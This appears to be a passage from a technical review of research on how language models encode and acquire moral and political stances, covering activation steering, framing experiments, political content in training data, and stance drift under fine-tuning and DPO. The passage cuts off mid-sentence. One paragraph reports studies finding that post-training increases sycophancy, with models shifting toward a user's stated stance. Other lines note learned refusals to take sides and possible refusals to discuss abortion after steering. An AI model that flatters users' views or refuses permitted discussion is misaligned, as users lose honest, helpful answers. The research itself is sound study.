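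Human taxonomies are also more useful for explaining stances. A reader can infer which side an answer about abortion takes from whether it ranks self-direction above tradition, but not from whether it is clear and thorough. Human taxonomies are less useful for answers that take no side. On Schwartz's original circle, a model that carefully presents both positions could look like a person torn between self-direction and tradition. Ye and colleagues' rationality factor includes neutrality, so it could help distinguish a model that avoids taking sides from one that weighs both values equally.

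## Whether the encoded values drive the answers

Information that a probe can read from a model's activations may have no effect on the model's answers. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that a sympathetic account of a killing gave (3, 1) while a condemning account of the same killing gave (−3, 1). A probe could tell the accounts apart perfectly from the first number. But if the later layers used only the second number, which is 1 in both cases, to determine whether the killing was justified, the model would give the same answer for both accounts.

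A model may well encode the tone of a story because tone helps it predict the next sentence, even if tone has no effect on its answers to moral questions.

### Steering and dose-response

Steering tests whether a concept direction can affect the answers. Its simplest form adds a fixed amount of the direction to the activations:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push, with negative values pushing the other way. Activations are much longer in some models than in others, so the same $\alpha$ can change some models far more than others. Yu and colleagues therefore express the strength as $\rho = \alpha/\bar{r}$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average length of the activations at that layer. If the average length is 50, a push of 5 has a $\rho$ of 0.10.

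They used seven strengths and computed the model's expected ratings on the MFQ-2 questionnaire at each one. With invented care scores, the results might look like this:

| $\rho$ | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care score | 3.42 | 3.57 | 3.63 | 3.70 | 3.78 | 3.84 | 3.97 |
| Change $\Delta S$ | −0.28 | −0.13 | −0.07 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.14 | +0.27 |

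The slope of the best-fitting line is

$$k = \frac{\sum \rho\,\Delta S}{\sum \rho^2} = \frac{0.1445}{0.105} \approx 1.38,$$

so the strongest push raises the care score by about 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A score that rises with a positive push and falls with a negative one is better evidence than a single shift, which could come from disturbing the model in any way at all.

### Steering the moral foundations

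Yu and colleagues steered 14 models along the directions for the five original foundations, for a total of 70 combinations of model and foundation. In 68 combinations, they found a layer where the score for the matching foundation rose and fell almost in proportion to the steering strength. The two exceptions were care and authority in the post-trained version of Qwen3-30B.

The 68 successes are weaker evidence than they appear. If a push is small enough, a model's output will change roughly in proportion to it, whatever the direction. Even a meaningless direction would raise the care score at some layers and lower it at others. Yu and colleagues tried every layer and, among those that fitted a line well, kept the one with the steepest rise. Steering along random directions would show how many of the 68 successes to expect by chance, but their steering results don't include this comparison.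 They also scored only the foundation that matched the direction, and a push that made a model choose higher numbers for every statement would have raised the care score too.

Post-training strengthened the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but weakened it in the four Qwen models. The slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral. At the strongest push, this corresponds to an increase in the change from 0.08 to 0.28 points in Llama and from 0.03 to 0.52 points in Mistral. In the Qwen models, the slope after post-training was between a quarter and a half of its value in the base model.

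Yu and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as a suppression of steerability, but Qwen may just have become more certain of its ratings. Suppose a model computes its probabilities from a score for each answer, and a push raises the score for 5 relative to the score for 4 by a fixed amount. A model evenly split between the two answers might move from an expected rating of 4.50 to 4.62. With the same push, a model that gave 4 a probability of 99% would move only from 4.01 to 4.016. The second model would look much harder to steer, although the push had the same effect on its scores.

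Steering also shifted some foundations more easily than others. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, a given amount of steering changed care the most and authority less than a fifth as much as care. Yu and colleagues got larger effects on authority and loyalty when they instead steered with the sum of the ten sparse autoencoder features closest to each foundation's direction. Across four models, the same amount of steering had a larger effect with these features than with the ordinary direction in 17 of 20 cases.

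This shows that a small set of features is enough to change the ratings, but the features may not mean what their labels suggest. Some of those linked to authority have little to do with obedience. Finding out which features change the ratings would require steering with each one separately.

### Effects on Schwartz's values and politics

If steering changes something broader than a model's answers to one questionnaire, it should also change the model's answers to others. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues built a direction that runs from authority to care. Moving a model towards care should raise two of Schwartz's values, universalism and benevolence, and lower tradition and conformity. It should also make the model describe its politics as more liberal.

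This test is stronger than the first. Yu and colleagues chose the layer using only the moral questionnaire and kept it fixed, so they couldn't pick whichever layer gave the best result for Schwartz's values. They also centred the ratings, so a general rise in them wouldn't count as an effect.

Of the 84 changes in Schwartz's values (six outcomes in each of 14 models), 64 (76%) had the predicted sign. But these results are far from independent, because two of the six outcomes are broader groups that contain the other four values. The signs within a model also tend to be right or wrong together. All six were right in eight models, and all six were wrong in the base version of Mistral. Many of the changes were also small. In the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest push raised universalism by 0.07 points and lowered conformity by 0.24 on a six-point scale.

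The political result was no better than chance. Steering the models towards care made four of them describe themselves as more liberal and six as more conservative, while the other four hardly changed. Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is noisy and that post-training makes models less likely to state their politics. Post-training can't explain why four of the base models moved in the wrong direction. Yu and colleagues still write in the main text that steering recovered the known link between binding foundations and conservatism, but this result doesn't support that claim.

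In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues also found that moral steering didn't carry over to politics. They built a direction that separates deontological reasoning, which judges acts by rules and duties, from consequentialist reasoning, which judges them by their results. Steering Mistral-7B along this direction changed its moral reasoning as intended but had no clear effect on two political tests.

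When Hollbeck and colleagues steered Mistral towards positive emotions, its answers to a German voting advice quiz did move to the left, and negative emotions moved them to the right. The quiz's ranking of parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. A shift in an answer on welfare or immigration after steering towards care could therefore come from emotional tone rather than moral concern. Two other models gave the same answer to about nine in ten quiz questions regardless of steering. One was a post-trained Qwen2.5, which fits the idea that Qwen's answers are hard to move because it gives them with such high certainty.

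### Framing that a base model doesn't use

In *Decoded but Unused* (2026), Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether a model uses moral information that arises naturally from a text. They wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract version of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, then asked the base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B whether the actions were justified.

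A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers subtracted the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes" and compared the sympathetic and condemning versions:

| | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe for the framing | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift towards "Yes" | 0.04 | 12.18 |
| Share of dilemmas with a shift towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
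| Cosine between framing and judgment at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe could detect the framing almost equally well in both models, but the framing changed only the post-trained model's answers. That model's average score went from about −12, a near-certain "No", to 0.10, roughly even odds.

The cosine in the last row measures how far the framing lies along the direction that separates "Yes" from "No":

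$$c_\ell = \cos\left(\bar{\mathbf{s}}_\ell - \bar{\mathbf{c}}_\ell,\ \mathbf{w}_{\text{Yes}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{No}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{s}}_\ell$ and $\bar{\mathbf{c}}_\ell$ are the average activations for the sympathetic and condemning versions at layer $\ell$, and the $\mathbf{w}$ are the weights that turn the final activation into logits. In the base model the two directions are almost at right angles at every layer, as in the example with two numbers.

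Konrad and colleagues then used activation patching on the post-trained model. At layer 20, they replaced the last token's activation for a sympathetic version with the one for the condemning version, which moved the answer 89% of the way to the condemning answer. The reverse swap moved it 52% of the way to the sympathetic answer, perhaps because the model tends to condemn by default. They also replaced the output of ten attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, with those heads' average output. This cut the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads left it at about 12.4. These interventions use or remove activity that the texts themselves produced, so they are better evidence of what the model normally uses than adding a direction is.

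However, the framing may work through more than one direction. *Shingeki no Features*, a related study of 40 of the dilemmas, reports that steering along the average framing direction closed less than 5% of the gap in judgment. But when Konrad and colleagues removed a set of four directions at layer 25, nearly all of the shift disappeared. Failing to steer a model with one direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

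The post-trained model didn't always follow the narrator. In 15 of the 17 dilemmas where the shift went the other way, the narrator of the sympathetic version was a wrongdoer, such as an abusive parent or a war criminal. The model may also have recognised the plots. When the researchers replaced the names in the *Attack on Titan* dilemmas with neutral labels, the shift fell from 8.96 to 6.19.

The claim that post-training connects framing to judgment is based on a single pair of models. The shift appeared in nine other post-trained models, but that doesn't show what their base versions do. Gemma's base model may also not treat the prompt as a question, in which case it would show no shift whatever its activations contained. Researchers could check this by testing whether it answers easy yes-or-no questions correctly in the same format, or after a few worked examples. Patching can't distinguish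 between these explanations because it measures how much of a gap it closes, and the base model has almost no gap to close.

### Do the two studies conflict?

Konrad and colleagues conclude that framing has no causal effect on the base model's judgment, while Yu and colleagues changed base models' ratings by steering them. Steering shows that the later layers respond to an added direction, whereas the framing test measures whether ordinary differences between texts are enough to change an answer. In the base versions of Llama and Mistral, even the strongest steering moved the ratings by less than a tenth of a point. Both results can be true, because a base model could have a link between moral information and its answers that steering detects but that is too weak to show up in the framing test.

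The studies also use different measures. An expected rating picks up small changes in probability, while Konrad and colleagues look for a shift between "Yes" and "No". Sympathetic framing and moral foundations are different concepts too, and the studies share no base model.

The rise in Llama and Mistral after post-training fits Konrad and colleagues' account, but the fall in Qwen doesn't. Testing a base Qwen model on the framed dilemmas would be especially informative. Yu and colleagues found that the base model's ratings were easy to steer, so if framing still had no effect on it, the difference between steering and normal use would explain the disagreement. If framing did change its answers, post-training couldn't be what connects the encoded values to the answers in every model.

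*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* takes a position between the two. It studied 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the moral signal that affects answers lies in a small set of shared directions. The base models already had these directions, and supervised fine-tuning reshaped them more than later preference optimization did. If that holds generally, comparing only base and finished models misses the stage where most of the change happens.

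### Virtue, rules and consequences

Because Yu and colleagues' directions point towards violations, adding the care direction may make a model treat a situation as one in which someone could be hurt. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, instead built directions that run from vice to virtue within each foundation. They used pairs of sentences with the same beginning. In one pair, set at an animal shelter, the speaker either shows compassion by volunteering or shows apathy by ignoring the animals. They call the difference in means between the two kinds of sentence a moral vector.

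Hu and colleagues report that adding these vectors to Llama-3.1 moved both its internal activations and its written answers towards virtue. The internal change is weaker evidence, because the probes that detected it were trained on the same kind of sentences as the vectors. The endings also contain words from a moral dictionary, such as "compassion" and "apathy", so a vector may partly encode vocabulary. They tried to check for this by training probes in English and Chinese and testing them in the other language. Some, such as those for violations of sanctity, transferred well in both directions. Probes for care worked much better from Chinese to English than the other way round, and those for cheating transferred poorly in both directions. So the vectors may capture something beyond English words for some foundations, but not for all.

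A virtue vector could also just make a model more approving or more disapproving. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) separates the style of moral reasoning from the verdict by using texts that combine each style with each verdict. In three post-trained models, the directions for style and verdict were each almost unrelated to the other property. Steering along the style direction had a large effect, and results on conflicting pairs of texts ruled out a tendency to accept everything. Yu and colleagues' tests of the foundations would benefit from a similar design, with some statements that a person who cares about harm should reject.

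In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) look for the places in a model where the processing of utilitarian reasoning (a form of consequentialism) and deontological reasoning is shared and then splits into separate branches. They block the branch for the unwanted style and leave everything before it unchanged. Blocking alone increased the wanted style on real-life moral dilemmas. This suggests that the model was already using those branches, since blocking only removes part of the model's own processing. They then find two directions that separate the styles and make the smallest change along them that matches weights chosen by the user, such as mostly utilitarian with some regard for duties.

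### Steering political essays

Most of the evidence on moral foundations comes from ratings, but *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) tested steering on written text. The researchers asked three models to write a statement as each of 552 American politicians and recorded the activations of every attention head. They then trained probes to predict each politician's position on a liberal-to-conservative scale that political scientists compute from voting records. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the probe on the best head ranked politicians it hadn't been trained on with a correlation of 0.85, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the positions.

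The models might have memorised the positions of famous politicians, so Kim and colleagues applied the same probes to statements in the voice of 400 news outlets. The predictions still correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with ratings of the outlets' slant, so the probes probably found a more general difference between liberal and conservative text.

Kim and colleagues then pushed the most predictive attention heads towards the political left or right while the models wrote about nine issues, including abortion and climate change. GPT-4o rated the slant of the 1,134 texts, and its ratings agreed closely with those of ten people from across the political spectrum. A stronger conservative push made the texts more conservative in all three models. In Llama-2 the correlation between push and slant was 0.61, so the push accounted for a little over a third of the variation. The effect was most reliable on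 immigration and abortion, and weaker on trust in science and free speech, where Kim and colleagues suspect the range of possible stances is narrower.

This is good evidence that changing activations can change the stance of an essay. But the direction comes from the model imitating politicians, so pushing the model along it may be much like telling it to write as a Republican. The result doesn't show that the model's default stance on abortion comes from the same direction. One left–right axis can also mix up different political concepts, so Hu, Yang and colleagues learn separate directions for several political dimensions in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*.

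### Side effects

Strong steering can change a model's answers by damaging the model. Kim and colleagues found that texts became incoherent beyond a certain strength. Yu and colleagues checked 11 of their 14 models on 2,000 MMLU questions. Within the range they used for the moral questionnaire, accuracy fell by at most 2.25 percentage points. At twice that strength, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.2 points. Steering with sparse features had a stronger effect than steering with the ordinary direction, but it lowered the accuracy of the post-trained Llama-3.1-8B by up to 3.45 points within the normal range, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary direction.

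This check is uninformative for the post-trained Qwen3-30B. The model scored 26% before any steering, about what guessing would give, so steering could hardly lower its score. Yu and colleagues read its answer from the next token, but the model may need to write out some reasoning first. If so, its ratings on the moral questionnaire are also doubtful, which might explain why both failed combinations came from this model.

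MMLU wouldn't detect many of the side effects that matter to users. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't fully measure changes in refusals, bias or toxic language. A model steered towards care could keep all its factual knowledge and still start refusing to discuss abortion.

### Moving an answer and explaining it

Steering tests whether a direction can change an answer, but a model might never use that direction by itself. To find out whether it does, researchers can remove the direction from an ordinary activation:

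$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{v}$$

If removing a direction changes the answer more than removing random directions does, the model probably relied on the information encoded in that direction. If the answer stays the same, the information may still affect it by another route, as the framing results show. To test a moral foundation such as care, one could remove the care direction while a model judges stories about cruelty and disobedience. If the model relies on that direction, it should become more lenient about cruelty in particular.

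The test should also measure what the model does, as well as its ratings or verdicts. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares what a model says a person called Dana should do with the option the model picks when it has to act, and counts the cases where its action breaks a norm that its judgment respected. In that study the model reasons before it judges but acts with its first token, so some of the difference could come from the reasoning. If the model could reason equally long before both, the same comparison could show whether steering towards care changes what it does or only what it says Dana should do.

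## What pretraining and post-training do to stances

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check where a model's stance on abortion or immigration came from. But Ai2 releases the pretraining text and fine-tuning examples for its OLMo 3 models, along with copies of the models from each stage of training, so researchers can compare the opinions in the data with those in the models' answers.

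### How much of the data is political

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six datasets. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label covers non-political documents, such as cooking recipes, as well as balanced reports on elections. The prompt told the models to consider partisan vocabulary (such as "death tax" or "estate tax"), the policies a document favours, and what it leaves out. If only one model labelled a document as left- or right-leaning, the researchers used that label. If one model chose left and the other chose right, they used Gemma's label.

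| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of OLMo 3's pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
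| Dolci DPO | Preference optimization of OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Political documents make up about 5% of the pretraining samples. Their share of the full collections is lower, because Ceron and colleagues left code and mathematics out of the samples. The post-training data is less political but more lopsided.

The true imbalance may be larger, because on news articles that people had labelled, the classifier found only 59% of the left-leaning ones, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones. Ceron and colleagues also counted pages from 94 popular American news sites in three of the pretraining datasets, and 80% to 86% of those pages came from left-leaning sites. Since 74 of the 94 sites count as left-leaning, this probably reflects American news publishing more than how developers select pages.

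The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents on a particular issue can differ from the overall ratio. Left-leaning documents were more often about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones about taxes, Christianity, guns and abortion law. Much of a model's training text about abortion law could therefore come from right-leaning documents even if its data leans left overall.

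### Do the model's stances match the data?

For this reason, Ceron and colleagues also measured stances on eight policy issues. GPT-5.4 mini labelled the documents, and each dataset got a score for each issue,

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{support}} - n_{\text{oppose}}}{n_{\text{support}} + n_{\text{oppose}}}.$$

In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 217 opposed it. The difference, 622, divided by the total, 1,056, gives a score of 0.59. The models' scores come from 239 statements in European voting advice quizzes. Each model generated 2,160 agree-or-disagree responses to each statement, across six wordings of the statement and 12 versions of the instructions.

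Across the eight issues, the data scores and the model scores had an average correlation of 0.88. For the base version of OLMo 3, the correlation with its pretraining data, Dolma 3, was 0.92. The correlation with the data for each later stage was 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference optimization. On each issue, OLMo 3 leaned the same way at every stage, and only the strength of the lean changed. Pythia's correlation (0.66) was not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers.

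Ceron and colleagues accept that these correlations don't show that the data caused the stances. The estimates are also imprecise because they cover only eight issues; the confidence interval for Falcon 2 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A bigger problem is that the pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. Given how closely RefinedWeb matches Dolma 3, Falcon's answers must have a correlation of at least 0.70 with Dolma 3, which was not part of its training data. The results therefore can't show whether a model learned its stances from its own data or resembles English-language web text in general.

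A correlation also ignores scale. If a dataset scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and the model scored 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation would be 1, although the model is far more one-sided than its data. To show that the data causes the stances, researchers would have to train two models on datasets that differ only in their political content and compare their answers.

### Tracking stances during fine-tuning

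Bhatia and colleagues ran training experiments, but only on post-training. They built their test from PRISM, a set of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries had written to chatbots. GPT-4o turned the prompts into questions, and a program grouped them into 22 clusters. The researchers kept 11 topics on which people clearly hold different values, including abortion, immigration, climate change, religion and the death penalty. They removed questions without a value conflict and drew 50 per topic, for 550 in total.

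They measured the stance distribution, the shares of support, neutrality and opposition, at many points during training and summarized the changes with two numbers. The drift magnitude is the change in the share of stance $s$ on topic $T$ between two points $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

The drift time is the fraction of training that passes before the share gets close to its most extreme value:

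$$\text{drift time} = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\eta^{\text{total}}$ is the number of training steps, and $\eta^{\text{ext}}$ is the number of steps until the share is within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Drift time means little if the share hardly moves. In one run, support for the death penalty changed by 0.00 and had a drift time of 1.00, which only reflects when the largest of several tiny fluctuations occurred.

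Bhatia and colleagues took base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples.

Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved their first checkpoint at about that point, so the change may have been even faster. Training on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support by 0.15. The other models and topics showed the same contrast.

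The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced answer, so a model trained on WildChat mostly learns to decline to take sides, a habit of the dataset's source, GPT-3.5. Alpaca's examples are supportive on topics that appeal to different political camps, which looks more like general agreeableness than a political lean. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach opinions.

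Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values, while Ceron and colleagues find that the base model already leans the same way as the finished one. The apparent conflict may arise because the two studies measure different things. Agreeing or disagreeing with a statement mostly shows which side a model leans towards, while free answers also show how often it takes a side. Pretraining could determine which way a model leans, and fine-tuning could determine how often it takes a side.

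Comparisons with base models also need caution. A base model may ramble instead of answering, and a judge would probably label that output neutral. Some of the early drift that Bhatia and colleagues measured could just be the model learning to answer questions.

### Preference optimization on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training their fine-tuned models with PPO, DPO or SimPO. They used two standard collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, in which the chosen answer is the one that raters found more helpful, honest or harmless. The table shows the change in support, neutrality and opposition, in that order, after training on UltraFeedback:

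| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05, −0.05, +0.01 | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.20, −0.18, −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07, −0.13, +0.06 | +0.02, −0.12, +0.10 | +0.01, −0.10, +0.10 |
| SimPO | +0.11, −0.10, 0.00 | +0.18, −0.17, −0.01 | +0.27, −0.24, −0.03 |

Nearly all the drift times were between 0.14 and 0.42, so most of the change came early. The paper describes the effect as minimal or absent. That is fair for abortion, but SimPO changed stances on climate change by more than the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration. Neutrality also fell in all nine cases, probably because raters prefer helpful answers to refusals, so training removes some of the refusals that the models learned from WildChat.

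### Why pairs with the same stance don't change it

Bhatia and colleagues say the changes were small because the chosen and rejected answers in a pair usually take nearly the same stance. They measured the difference in stance, or value gap, as the distance between the two answers' stance distributions. The gap was close to zero for most pairs in both collections, and the answers differed in length, tone or style instead.

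Suppose a model has only four possible answers to the question whether abortion should be legal. Each answer either supports or opposes legal abortion, and each is either detailed or brief. Let $s$ be 1 for support and 0 for opposition, let $d$ be 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a brief one, and let the probability of an answer $y$ be proportional to $e^{as+bd}$. Training can change $a$, the model's preference for support, and $b$, its preference for detail. DPO's loss depends on the model only through the log-ratio of the probabilities of the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$, which is

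$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} = a(s_w - s_l) + b(d_w - d_l).$$

If both answers support legal abortion, $s_w - s_l$ is zero and $a$ drops out of the loss. No value of $a$ makes the loss any smaller, so training has no reason to change it. If the answers take opposite stances and are equally detailed, $b$ drops out instead. The table starts with a model that supports legal abortion 70% of the time and shows the effect of raising either $b$ or $a$ by 1:

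| | Support, detailed | Support, brief | Oppose, detailed | Oppose, brief | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 70% |
| Same stance, detailed answer chosen | 51% | 19% | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Same detail, supporting answer chosen | 43% | 43% | 7% | 7% | 86% |

In the second row, the model argues both sides of the issue in more detail, but its stance hasn't changed. The result would be the same if both answers in every pair opposed legal abortion. Counting left-leaning documents in preference data, as Ceron and colleagues did, therefore can't show which way preference optimization pushes a model. The direction depends on whether the chosen answers lean further left than the rejected ones.

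A real model doesn't represent stance and style as two separate numbers. If its supportive answers tend to be more detailed than its opposing ones, training it to give more detail could also shift its stance slightly toward support.

### Preference data built to change stances

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two collections and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write one answer in favour and one against. In one version of the data, the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other it was always the rejected one. The table shows how much the share of the chosen stance changed in the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat:

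| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Climate change | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Direct preference optimization (DPO) could turn a model that was mostly neutral on abortion into one that nearly always supported or nearly always opposed it. So preference optimization can change stances when the preferred and rejected responses in the training pairs express different ones.

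The differences between the methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's tiny effects to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and found larger shifts with a weaker penalty. They attribute SimPO's modest effects to its margin, since the pressure to change fades once the chosen answer is far enough ahead of the rejected one. But their learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. These are common settings for each method, so the results are a reasonable guide to what developers would see, but they don't show that DPO would still move stances the most at equal learning rates.

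The paper also says that DPO mainly amplifies a stance the model already has and only partly moves the model towards the opposite one. This fits Qwen-3-4B, where DPO raised support for immigration by 0.56 but opposition by only 0.16. It fits Llama less well, because the gains on abortion and climate change were larger when the chosen answers opposed them.

The value gap can't fully explain the changes in stance either. With PPO, training on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs raised support for climate action by 0.20, while training on pairs built to raise it increased it by only 0.05. UltraFeedback has more than six times as many pairs, so the model trained for longer, but ordinary preference data can evidently change a model's stances.

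The type of contrast in the preference pairs also seems to matter in Ai2's own training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct acquired a preference for harmless options during DPO, where the pairs compare chat answers. OLMo 3 32B Think went through the same stages but didn't acquire this preference, and its DPO pairs compare strong reasoning with weak reasoning. The models differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled test.

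Preference optimization can also make a model more willing to agree with its user without changing its answers to neutral questions. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured how far a user's stated stance moves a model's answers towards agreement. Post-training increased this effect in all four open training pipelines the paper examined, most sharply in OLMo 3.1 32B, where it rose from 19 to 42 points at the DPO stage. The stage responsible may vary. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning raised one kind of sycophancy in the small model SmolLM3 and later preference training lowered it slightly.

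### Default collapse and lost perspectives

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse from in-context steerability. Default collapse means that a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective. In-context steerability is the model's ability to take up another perspective when the prompt asks for it. A model that favours legal abortion by default, for example, could still write an excellent pro-life speech on request. This kind of steering uses written instructions, whereas earlier experiments steered activations.

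They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers that represent opposite ends of a cultural dimension, in this case how well a person tolerates uncertainty. For each of six dimensions, they trained one copy of a model towards each end and tested it on new questions. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions to answer from either perspective. These are the averages for Llama-3.1:

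| | Before training | After one-sided fine-tuning | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognizes which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After fine-tuning, the model gave the trained answer to almost every question even when the prompt told it to do the opposite. The effect carried over to questions about work and family, which were not in the training data.

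The last row of the table suggests that the model could no longer identify which answer matched the assigned perspective, rather than identifying it and giving a different one. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the model on only this matching task. Afterward, it could follow instructions again and mostly kept its trained default. The matching prompts and the instructions have similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that wording.

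Recognition may also matter less for political opinions. A follow-up used questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. The untrained Llama model recognized the matching answers for only 13% of these questions but followed instructions for both sides on 46%.

Multiple-choice tests greatly exaggerate the loss, as they have exaggerated other effects. When the models answered in their own words, a judge rated how well they argued for the requested side, from 1 (arguing for the opposite side) to 7. For the side that training had opposed, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, but the answers still leaned towards the requested side.

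A model's default can collapse without a large loss of steerability. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, its default collapsed almost completely at every setting. The model could still follow both perspectives on more than 80% of questions with the strongest tie to the original model, but on fewer than 25% with the weakest.

When annotators disagree, training with a reward model multiplies the odds of one perspective over another by roughly $e^{\kappa\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward and $\kappa$ is larger when training ties the model less tightly to its starting point. With a reward difference of only 0.1 and a $\kappa$ of 50, the odds grow by a factor of about 148, so a model that was evenly split would choose the perspective with the higher reward about 99% of the time.

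At the strongest pressure tested, models chose the trained side on 92% of questions when the preference labels were unanimous and on 93% when a quarter of the labels favoured the other side. With a 55 to 45 split, they still chose the trained side on 70% of questions. If three quarters of annotators preferred answers in favour of legal abortion, this kind of training could therefore produce a model that nearly always favours it, with the minority's view almost absent from its default answers.

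Dierking and colleagues don't present these models as typical of deployed chatbots, whose training combines many goals and rarely emphasizes a single value this strongly. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, GPT-5.5 moved towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, so it could still express either side's position.

As a remedy, they propose setting a target for how often each perspective should appear and penalizing the model for departing from it. In theory, the best compromise for a single prompt is

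$$p(s) \propto p_{\text{reward}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha},$$

where $p_{\text{reward}}$ is the mix of perspectives that reward training alone would produce, $q$ is the target, and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. If reward training led to 95% support for legal abortion and the target was 50%, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would give about 81%.

In practice, the target applies to the average over many prompts, so that a model doesn't have to change its answer each time someone repeats a question. In two small experiments, the mix of perspectives moved closer to the target. But a model could meet an average target by always taking one side on some abortion questions and the other side on the rest. A user who asked only one of those questions would still get a one-sided answer.

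## Fine-tuning on the text of online communities

Bhatia and colleagues had a language model write one-sided answers in order to shift a model's stance on abortion. Researchers also train models on the one-sided text that online communities write. Most of them want a model that can stand in for the group. They fine-tune it on the posts of, for example, Republicans on Twitter or the members of a diet forum, and then question the model instead of polling the members. The method is inexpensive, but it only works if the model learns what the members think and not just how they write.

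### How posts change a stance

Suppose two groups often write sentences that begin "Climate change is a", and the next word is always one of three. The table gives invented numbers for the probability a model assigns to each word and how often each group uses it in posts.

| Next word | Model before training | Group A's posts | Group B's posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| crisis | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| hoax | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
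| topic | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Training on a group's posts lowers the average loss

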